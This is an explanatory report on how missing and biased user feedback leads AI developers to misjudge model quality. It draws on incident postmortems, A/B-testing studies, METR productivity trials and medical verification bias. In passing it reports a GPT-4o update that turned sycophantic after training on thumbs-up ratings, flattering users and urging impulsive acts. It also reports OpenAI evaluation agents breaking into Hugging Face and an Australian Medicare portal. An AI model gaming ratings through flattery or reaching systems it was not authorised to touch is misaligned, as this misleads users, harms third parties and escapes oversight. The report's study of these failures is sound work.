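A few thousand missing users can reverse a comparison between two versions. Suppose the new version crashed for 4,000 people before their phones reported anything, while every user of the old version was recorded. If 80% of the new version's 498,000 recorded users got what they wanted and none of the missing 4,000 did, its true success rate is 79.4%. An old version that scored 79.7% would look worse in the records, although it is better.

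The missing users can also be the most engaged ones. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test at MSN, the company's news site, which raised the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. People appeared to engage less with the new version, but the user counts didn't match the planned split. Some people had clicked so much on the new version that a bot-detection program misclassified them as bots and removed them from the results. After the team fixed this, the results showed that people engaged more with the new version.

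Microsoft found a mismatch in about 6% of its A/B tests. LinkedIn used to find mismatches in about 10% of tests that covered only users who met some condition, such as visiting a certain page. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page on the subject, warns that both companies had spent years fixing the causes, and that their figures can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan and colleagues, 2019) compares a mismatch to a fever, a symptom of many illnesses. Checking for a mismatch is simple, but finding the cause can take a long time.

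The check also misses losses that affect both versions equally. If a crash removes 1% of users from each version, the split stays even and the test passes. And because the check counts users, it counts someone as present if their login reaches the server, even if their thumbs-down doesn't.

### Wrong answers that look like normal completions

When the chatbot names the wrong tax form, the server logs a request completed without an error. A developer who counts completed requests as successes will overrate the system. To find the mistake, somebody needs *ground truth*, a correct answer they trust enough to check the chatbot's against.

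Rao and colleagues report that people who monitor AI systems often lack ground truth, which one paper they cite describes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after release. The translator could pay a tax adviser for the correct answer or wait for the tax office to provide it, but the office would never have provided it if nobody there had noticed the mistake.

Most of the evidence in their report is what practitioners said and wrote. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 people from federal agencies at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people at the largest. (That makes 216, although the report also gives a figure of over 250 participants.) Staff took notes, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The team also sorted excerpts from 87 papers in the same way.

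This is a reasonable way to find out what worries people in the field, and NIST's *New Report*, the March 2026 announcement of the publication, presents the report as a record of challenges and expert views. But nobody counted lost logs or checked answers, so the report can't show how many errors go unnoticed because ground truth is missing. People who attend a workshop on monitoring may also take its difficulties more seriously than the average product team does.

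### Records that staff may not read

Privacy rules or a contract can stop an AI company's staff from reading a conversation, so the company may learn nothing from it even if it keeps a complete record. Some business customers require the company not to keep their content at all.

OpenAI's *pacing our model development* describes a planned compromise for customers on such terms, which the company calls Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's software would analyse their content without letting staff see it, then discard the data and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse. This could help catch someone planning an attack. But a mistake on a tax form isn't abuse, so under that description the company would keep no record of it.

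Companies can also study summaries instead of conversations, but a summary detailed enough to reveal a particular mistake may also reveal who asked the question. A chart showing that 3% of conversations concern tax protects the translator's privacy, but it contains no information about her form.

These gaps could bias the developer's view in either direction. If the customers with the strictest privacy terms have the hardest tasks, leaving them out makes the system look better than it is. If those customers employ specialists who write careful instructions, leaving them out may make it look worse. Where engineers can read a conversation only after the user reports it, they will mostly read failures. Those conversations help them find bugs, but they can't estimate from them how often the system fails.

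### Errors in other companies' systems

Many people use a model through another company's product. If a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model, customers complain to the bank. Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of what AI companies disclose, which found that developers don't know how others use their models unless the companies that deploy them collect and share this information.

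Companies that deploy an AI system often have reasons not to report its errors to the developer. Their logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent, and they may have promised their own business customers confidentiality. A company that reports its failures may also face a lawsuit or lose business to a competitor that doesn't report its own.

Even companies that want to report an error may not know where to send it. According to Rao and colleagues, workshop participants were unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and the literature describes the lack of a central body that collects reports. Public databases of AI incidents exist, but each uses its own criteria. One participant complained that current monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Errors that interest journalists are therefore more likely to get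 into these databases than errors like the translator's tax form, so the databases will make the typical error look more dramatic than it is.

Developers have even fewer records of errors from open-weight models, which anyone can download. When someone runs one on their own computer, the developer receives no requests and so has no log to search. One participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The user may also have changed the model before it failed, so the developer might not be responsible for the error even if it learned of it.

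### Harm that appears later

Some harm takes so long to appear that nobody connects it with the conversation. By the time the tax office writes to the translator, the developer may have replaced the model twice. If she complains, the developer will then count her complaint against a model she never used, and the error will be missing from the record of the model that gave her the bad advice.

Other harm is too small for any one person to notice. Suppose a chatbot steers 100,000 people towards an insurance policy that costs them €10 a year too much. Together they lose €1 million a year, but few of them will compare enough policies to find out. Rao and colleagues cite a paper on the question of how incident reports can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in each case.

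Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects. A trial before approval may be too small to reveal a rare side effect, so regulators also rely on doctors and patients to report suspected ones afterwards. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of this reporting. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%.

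That range matters as much as the median. If a regulator receives 100 reports and 94% of side effects go unreported, there were about 1,700 side effects. At 82% the total would be about 560, and at 98% it would be 5,000. A regulator can know that most cases are missing without knowing how many there are, and two drugs with the same number of reports may differ ninefold in the number of side effects they cause.

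Applying the 94% to chatbots would be a mistake. Clicking thumbs-down takes less effort than filling in a form about a side effect, which should make reporting more common. But a doctor is trained to spot side effects and knows the patient's history, while the translator asked the chatbot because she didn't know the answer. Rao and colleagues also cite a warning that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can.

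### Three bugs in Claude, August 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the models' answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

The earliest bug dates from 5 August. It sent about 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the model that could handle very long inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the way they spread requests across machines, and more requests went to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

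Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other appeared when new code for choosing each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs to run on a particular chip. The fault sometimes removed the most likely word from consideration. A December 2024 patch had been hiding it by accident, and engineers had taken the patch out because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the fault changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

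The routing bug affected people unevenly, which the 0.8% average doesn't show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic received contradictory reports, which looked like random variation and didn't point to one cause.

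A small fault is hard to see in complaints, as an invented example shows. Suppose a system fails in 20% of cases and 4% of disappointed users click thumbs-down. Out of 100,000 requests, it gets 800 thumbs-down, and chance moves that number by about 28 either way. If requests on the wrong server fail twice as often and 0.8% of requests go there, the developer gets about 6 more thumbs-down, too few to notice. If 16% go there, it gets 128 more, which is hard to miss. With a hundred times the traffic, the smaller fault would add 640 thumbs-down, compared with chance variation of about 280. But new users, busy weekdays and critical news stories can also move the count by that much.

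Before release, Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests, performance measures, spot checks and a trial with a small group of users. In this case, the tests overstated Claude's performance for a few weeks. They missed the problems users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result would give full credit for such a recovery, even if a real user had to wait through it or point out the mistake.

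Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when engineers can look at conversations, particularly those users have not reported as feedback. These limits protect people who never agreed to let an engineer read their messages, but they kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers they needed to find the bugs.

Users did much of the detecting, and by late August their reports were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation. Later reports of trouble with another model, Opus 3, led it to undo the word-choice change there on 12 September. But engineers couldn't tell from the reports what had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the routine change to request routing, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. It deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and took about two more weeks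 to roll it out everywhere.

Customers of cloud partners had much less trouble. Requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs affected neither service. Anyone who judged Claude only by complaints from Anthropic's own platform would therefore have thought it performed worse for the partners' customers than it did.

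### Three changes to Claude Code, spring 2026

About half a year later, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, all in the product built around the models. Programmers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

| What changed | Began | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
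| Claude spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Seemed less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| A new instruction set word limits for Claude's messages | 16 April | 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change on purpose. Its tests had shown that less reasoning gave slightly worse results but much faster answers, and some users had complained of waits so long that the program seemed frozen. When others complained about the lower quality, the company made the setting easier to find, but most users left it on medium. People who keep a default setting may like it or may never have thought about it, so it is hard to know what the majority wanted, though a developer could easily have taken their inaction as approval.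 Anthropic acted on the complaints and restored the old setting.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions resumed after more than an hour idle, and a test that runs straight through has no idle period. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Even after engineers started looking, they took more than a week to confirm the cause.

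Some employees also used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had, so their experience was a sample from the wrong population, no matter how many hours they spent with it. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

Several weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the word limits. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. With enough evaluations, one will show a drop by chance, but that is less likely here because both models showed it, and undoing the change had little downside.

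Outside estimates of the decline vary widely. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, quotes the head of the security firm TrustedSec as saying his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. That figure can't be compared directly with the 3%, which concerns a single instruction that was in use for four days. Nolan also doesn't explain how the firm combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks into one number, so the 47% figure deserves little weight. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of its test tasks, almost no change from 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

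Anthropic says it began looking into complaints in early March but at first had trouble telling them apart from normal variation in feedback, as it had in 2025. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. According to Nolan, the company implied in its early replies that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic later said that people who sent feedback from inside Claude Code, or posted specific, reproducible examples, had made it possible to find and fix the faults.

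Many of those people were programmers, who tend to notice mistakes and complain about them. If a similar fault had affected only tax questions, the developer might have taken much longer to find it.

### How long discovery can take

Developers can't learn from a record until someone looks at it. Two incidents in 2026 involved AI agents that OpenAI was running internally, so the company had logs of their actions, but it took days to learn what had happened in one case and weeks in the other.

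One agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, between 11 and 13 July. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report, says that Hugging Face published a notice of the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's staff found clues in its logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke about the attack on or around 20 July, nine days after it began. The report relies partly on unnamed sources, and OpenAI said it contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them. Some of those sources said that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

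On 18 June in California, early on 19 June in Australia, the other agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had noted the incident internally by 12 August, up to 55 days later, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs.

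The difference may be due to who raised the alarm. Hugging Face noticed the attack and told the public, which gave OpenAI a reason to check its logs. In Australia nobody had noticed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but most wrong answers are like the Australian breach in that nobody outside the company reports them.

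Albanese also criticised OpenAI for not telling his government until 10 September, four weeks after its security team noted the incident. Information Age reports that OpenAI sent the message to an address where the public can report security problems, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox.

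## Do developers overrate their systems as a result?

Some developers have overrated their systems, and OpenAI has described in detail how it overrated a ChatGPT update in April 2025. It is much less clear how often this happens, or how much missing feedback contributes to it.

Missing feedback leads a developer to overrate a system only if the remaining feedback is biased, the bias makes the system look better than it is, and the developer believes the biased figure. Suppose a chatbot handles 80% of cases well but its ratings show 94%. A team that believes the 94% overrates the chatbot, while a team that knows happy users leave ratings more often, and so guesses that the true figure is nearer 80%, avoids the error. If the ratings show 50% instead, a team that believes them underrates the chatbot.

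There is good evidence that feedback can be badly biased, including from medical studies in which researchers knew the missing results. But the bias can make a system look either better or worse than it is. There is least evidence about what developers believe, since companies rarely publish what they thought of a system before they learned how good it was. OpenAI's account is an exception.

### The GPT-4o update

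OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a worse version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In part of the company's training, the model writes answers to a prompt and several reward signals score them. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The training then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

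The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, which seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model handled memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

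OpenAI then ran offline tests of the combined model in areas including mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the new version.

Some of the experts who try out each new OpenAI model said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good metrics despite these few people's concerns.

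The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, engineers changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says it launched the update because of the positive signals from users in the trial, and it calls that decision "the wrong call". This is strong evidence that a developer can believe an overly favourable figure.

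But this evidence comes from a single launch, which OpenAI explained publicly because it went badly. If unfair ratings had led the company to hold back a good update, it might have had no way of knowing, and it would have had little reason to write about it. The mistake also lasted only a few days, and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it discovered the problem.

### Who rated, and what they liked

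Selection bias in the A/B test could have misled OpenAI. Users who disliked the flattery may have left without rating it, while those who enjoyed it clicked thumbs-up.

The test could also have misled OpenAI through *measurement error*, here meaning that people gave a thumbs-up to bad answers. Suppose 100 people ask each version whether to send their boss an angry resignation letter tonight, and all of them rate the reply. The old version gives good advice to 70 people and bad advice to 30, but 10 of those 30 like it anyway. If everyone who gets good advice likes it, 80% of the ratings are positive. The new version gives good advice to only 60 people, but 36 of the other 40 like their bad advice, so 96% of its ratings are positive. The version with worse advice scores 16 points higher even though no ratings are missing.

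OpenAI explains that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, which fits measurement error better than selection bias. Comparing two answers side by side has the same weakness, since people may prefer the answer that agrees with them. But OpenAI doesn't report how many people in the trial left ratings or how they differed from those who didn't, so selection bias may also have contributed.

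The most important missing signal was a direct test for sycophancy. Such a test could present the model with a foolish plan and check whether it objects. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of its release process. User ratings can't replace a direct test, partly because someone may give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages them to send an angry letter, then regret sending it days later.

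Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training also made the A/B test a less independent check. A model trained to get thumbs-up will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether it gets them through better advice or flattery. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over such problems even when A/B results look good.

### Would complete feedback be enough?

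If people misjudge a system, getting all of them to respond won't correct the error. A randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, shows how large such an error can be. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI tools helped 16 experienced programmers work faster.

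The programmers chose 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, using the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working times, and most recorded their screens so the researchers could check what they did.

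The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well. But they misjudged the effect of the AI. Some said that working with it took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for saving time.

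All 16 programmers took part in the researchers' exit survey, so no user's opinion was missing. If the maker of the editor had relied on such a survey, it would still have heard that its product saved them a fifth of their time, when their work had taken almost a fifth longer.

The result doesn't apply to every programmer. There were only 16 participants, and they knew their projects very well, which left less for an AI to add. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to unfamiliar code or to later tools. The study measured users' beliefs, and the makers of the tools may have had more accurate ones.

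### A follow-up with its own missing cases

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, the returning programmers needed 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

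These figures probably make AI look less helpful than it was, because the experiment missed many of the cases where AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier.

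Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest. Over all 100 tasks, AI cuts the total time by 20%. If he keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of an experiment, the measured saving is only 7%. Randomly deciding which of the remaining tasks he does with AI doesn't correct this, because the experiment has no data on the 30 he left out.

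Tasks also dropped out of the data after the coin flip, because some programmers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI. One finished none of them. If programmers gave up on the slowest tasks, the measured average time without AI would be too short, again making AI look less helpful. Time had also become harder to measure, since people often worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

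METR concludes that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. We therefore can't tell from the follow-up whether programmers still overestimate their tools by as much as they did in the first trial.

Surveys can't settle the question either. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians for its three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because a person can finish a dashboard in a tenth of the time without adding much to a project that didn't need one.

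Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may be unusual. METR looked closely at the seven respondents who made the most extreme claims, reporting at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

Surveys have generally reported larger gains from AI than experiments have, but most of the experiments used older tools. The only study METR knows of that surveyed and tested the same people on the same measure is its own trial with 16 programmers. The evidence that users overrate these tools by about 40 percentage points therefore comes from a small group using AI from early 2025.

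### Medical tests and verification bias

Medical researchers have long studied results that exist for only some patients. Doctors often use a cheap test to look for a disease and a more expensive or unpleasant one to confirm it. If they give the second test mainly to patients who test positive on the first, their records will show few of the cases the first test missed. This is called *verification bias*, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction for it in 1983.

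*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 invented patients, 100 of them ill. The middle column below shows the figures if doctors confirm every result. The last column shows them if doctors confirm every positive result but only one in ten negative ones.

| | All results confirmed | Few negative results confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive test | 80 | 80 |
| Ill, negative test | 20 | 2 |
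| Healthy, positive test | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, negative test | 810 | 81 |
| Share of ill patients the test catches | 80% | 98% |
| Share of healthy patients it clears | 90% | 47% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 47% | 47% |

In the last column, the test seems to miss almost no ill patients, when it really misses one in five. It also seems to raise a false alarm for more than half of healthy patients, when the true figure is one in ten. The share of positive results that are correct doesn't change. The same missing data can therefore make the test look better or worse than it is, or have no effect, depending on the measure.

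An AI developer has this problem if staff mainly review conversations that an automated monitor has flagged. The monitor will seem to catch nearly every failure because hardly anyone looks at the conversations where it missed one.

Alonzo also reports on 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound of the heart under stress. Doctors examined the arteries of 62.5% of those with a positive result but only 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the patients they examined, the ultrasound had caught 74% of those with diseased arteries. Begg and Greenes's correction lowers that to 24%.

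The 24% is probably too low. The correction assumes that patients with a negative ultrasound were equally likely to be ill whether or not doctors examined their arteries. Of the 28 whom doctors examined, 15 were ill, which would mean that about 200 of the other 379 were too. But doctors probably examined the patients who worried them most, in which case fewer of the others were ill than the correction assumes.

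Better-designed studies give more convincing evidence. *Changes in ventricular depolarisation vectors* cites an analysis of 147 reports on exercise tests, which look for heart disease by recording the heart's electrical activity during exertion. On average, the tests caught 68% of ill patients and cleared 77% of healthy ones. *The electrocardiographic exercise test in a population with reduced workup bias* (1998) studied a group in which verification bias was smaller. In that group, the tests caught a smaller share of ill patients and cleared a larger share of healthy ones than in earlier studies, as expected if verification bias had affected those studies.

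Researchers assessing medical tests have often failed to notice the problem in their own data. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias their authors had not recognised. Another review found the same in at least a third of 54 studies of children. AI companies today may be more or less careful than these researchers.

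### Medical AI can look worse or better than it is

Two studies of medical AI show large errors in opposite directions. Both measure performance with *AUROC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) trained three models to predict whether common laboratory tests would give abnormal results. A hospital could use such a model to advise doctors against ordering a test when the model predicts the result with high confidence. But if a doctor follows the advice, there will be no result to check the prediction against, so the model's easiest predictions won't count towards its measured performance.

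Corbin and colleagues simulated this with records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics. The tests had already been done, so the researchers could hide the results that the model's advice would have prevented. The model's AUROC looked up to 20% lower on the remaining results than on the full set. The researchers warn that a hospital could scrap a successful model because of this error.

Missing results can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on which cases they come from. In a simulation with invented data, the model's true accuracy was 75%. It appeared to be 63% when the remaining results came mostly from hard cases, and 85% when they came mostly from easy ones.

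In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found an error in favour of models meant to detect a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm the reduction by catheterisation, threading a thin tube to the heart's arteries, but they do so only for some patients.

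The researchers trained three models on emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, using a stent or bypass surgery within ten days as a sign of disease. The models looked useful among patients who had the procedure, with AUROCs from 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to untested patients and checked who had a serious cardiac event within 30 days. The AUROCs were worse than chance in this group, at 0.381 to 0.478.

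Doctors' decisions may explain why the models got the order wrong. A patient with a normal ECG usually undergoes catheterisation only if something else looks alarming, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood test. So among patients who had the procedure, a normal ECG may be associated with a high risk of disease. A model given only the ECG can learn to treat a normal one as a bad sign, and then give high risk scores to healthy people whose doctors saw no need for the procedure.

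Some of the drop may come from the change in outcome, from needing a stent to having a cardiac event. But that can't easily explain all of it, because models trained on kinds of heart attack that tend to show up more clearly on an ECG did predict cardiac events among the same untested patients, with AUROCs from 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310. Among the tenth of untested patients it rated safest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

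The laboratory models seemed weaker than they were because their easy cases were missing, while the ECG models looked useful because nobody had tested them on the patients for whom they failed. A chatbot's developer can't tell from either study whether its own ratings are too high or too low.

### Do developers believe their ratings?

When ratings consist mostly of complaints, a developer who believed them would be too pessimistic about its system. For example, one deployed system scored 34% on raw ratings but 83% after a correction, and a developer who relied on the raw score might have withdrawn it.

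But a developer can also overrate a system by overcorrecting for the bias toward negative feedback. A team that knows unhappy users are more likely to give feedback may dismiss reports of a real problem as the usual complaints. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the two apart in feedback about Claude Code.

Developers also publicly acknowledge that their measures are incomplete. OpenAI calls its offline tests a proxy for how useful a model is and says that every reward signal "has its quirks". Microsoft's and Google's guides for product teams warn about the limits of feedback. These statements suggest that developers don't simply take ratings to be the truth.

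But they don't show that developers give ratings the right weight. OpenAI had experts try each model partly because it knew that automated tests and A/B tests might miss something. Before the April launch, those experts noticed that something was off, but the company still followed the ratings and usage figures.

There is a little evidence that knowing about a bias can make people more cautious. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in its 2026 survey. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their estimates towards the truth. They may also have adjusted too far, or AI may have helped less with their work.

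A direct test would compare a company's best estimate of its system's quality with a random audit of the same traffic. If the company estimated that reviewers would approve 90% of conversations, and they approved 80% of a random sample of 1,000, it would have overrated its system by about 10 points, with a margin of about 2.5 points either way. The company would have to state what it believed rather than the number on its dashboard, because its team may already discount that number.

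OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update includes no such comparison, and METR's first trial tested the beliefs of users and outside experts. This evidence shows that a developer can trust favourable figures that turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't establish that most developers overrate their systems, or by how much.

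## How far can the data in hand be corrected?

A developer can correct ratings for differences that the log records, for example when some topics draw more ratings than others. But the developer can't work out from the ratings alone how much more readily disappointed users rate than satisfied ones. That number has to come from somewhere else, and if it is wrong, the corrected figure will be wrong too.

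### Reweighting by topic

Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 cases, of which 8,000 are requests for help with emails and 2,000 are programming questions. Email users rate 1% of the answers they get, which gives 80 ratings, 72 of them positive. Programmers rate 10% of theirs, which gives 200 ratings, 120 of them positive. Of the 280 ratings, 69% are positive, but 200 come from programmers, who brought a fifth of the cases.

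*Post-stratification* gives each topic its proper weight:

estimated quality = sum over topics of (topic's share of all cases × positive share of its ratings)

Here that is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%, or 84%.

Post-stratification assumes that within each topic, good and bad answers are equally likely to get a rating. If disappointed users in both topics were four times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, true quality would be 97% for emails, 86% for programming and 95% overall. Post-stratification would then remove only a little over half of the error.

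Narrower topics make the assumption easier to believe, since people asking about the same thing are more alike. But splitting the 280 ratings among 200 topics would leave fewer than two per topic on average. Narrow topics also can't remove the main problem. Morandi and Viswanathan give the example of password resets, where frustrated users may still rate more readily than satisfied ones.

Pollsters and statistical offices routinely make similar assumptions. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls it implausible that people who ignore voluntary surveys do so at random, but notes that most survey designers use weights that assume they do.

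### Weighting by the chance of a response

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each rated case as many times as it takes to stand in for the unrated ones like it. If a case had a 1% chance of getting a rating, its rating counts 100 times:

estimated quality = (1/N) × sum over positive ratings of 1/p

N is the total number of cases, and p is the chance that a given case gets a rating. In the example, the 72 positive ratings from email users count 100 times each and the 120 from programmers count 10 times each. That makes 8,400 good cases out of 10,000, or 84% again. The two methods always agree if the developer estimates p as each topic's response rate. Weighting is more flexible, because p can also depend on the device, the time of day and anything else in the log.

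A rating that had a one in 1,000 chance of being given counts as 1,000 cases, so a few odd ratings can change the estimate a lot. Statisticians often divide by the sum of the weights instead of N, which usually makes the estimate more stable but adds a small bias.

Wrong probabilities do more damage. If a case gets a rating 4% of the time but the developer assumes 1.6%, it is given 2.5 times the weight it should have. The invented system from earlier handles 80% of cases well but appears to handle only 50% well, because users rate 1% of good cases and 4% of bad ones. A developer who uses the overall response rate of 1.6% for every case will still get 50%.

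### Ratings of films and songs

Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have used this kind of weighting for a decade. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so bad films are underrepresented in the ratings.

In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues showed how badly selection bias can mislead. They took 100,000 real film ratings, filled in the missing ones with a statistical model to get a complete table, and then hid about 95% of it. A rating of four or five stars was 64 times as likely to stay visible as a rating of one star.

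They then compared two made-up predictors on this table. The first predicted five stars for some films that users would give one star, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of films that users would give four. The first predictor was worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars across the whole table, compared with 0.026 for the second. On the visible ratings alone, it seemed far better, with an error of 0.011 compared with 0.173. Weighting recovered both true figures.

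This was possible because the researchers had set the probabilities themselves and knew them exactly. A company that decides at random which advertisement to show also knows its probabilities. But a chatbot developer doesn't know how likely each user is to click thumbs-down, because it doesn't control who does.

Schnabel and colleagues tried two ways of estimating unknown probabilities. One predicts from recorded facts, such as a shopper's age and the type of coat, whether the shopper will rate something. This again assumes that the rating itself makes no difference. The other method lets the probability depend on the rating:

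chance of rating an r-star item = (share of ratings with r stars × overall response rate) / (share of all items worth r stars)

The log supplies both numbers in the numerator, but the denominator has to come from a random sample. The researchers had one for a set of Yahoo song ratings, because 5,400 users had each rated ten randomly chosen songs. They used 5% of these ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the probabilities. The resulting model predicted the other random ratings with a mean squared error of 0.99, compared with 1.89 without weighting. For the coats, where they used only recorded facts, the error fell from 1.20 to 1.09. The smaller gain may be due to the weaker method or to the different data.

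The second method is circular for a chatbot developer, because it requires the number the developer wants to find. With thumbs, the "share of all items worth r stars" is the share of cases the system handled well, which is the chatbot's quality. In a recommender system, that number is only a step towards predicting what each user will like. A developer who had a random sample of verdicts could estimate the chatbot's quality directly from it, without the correction.

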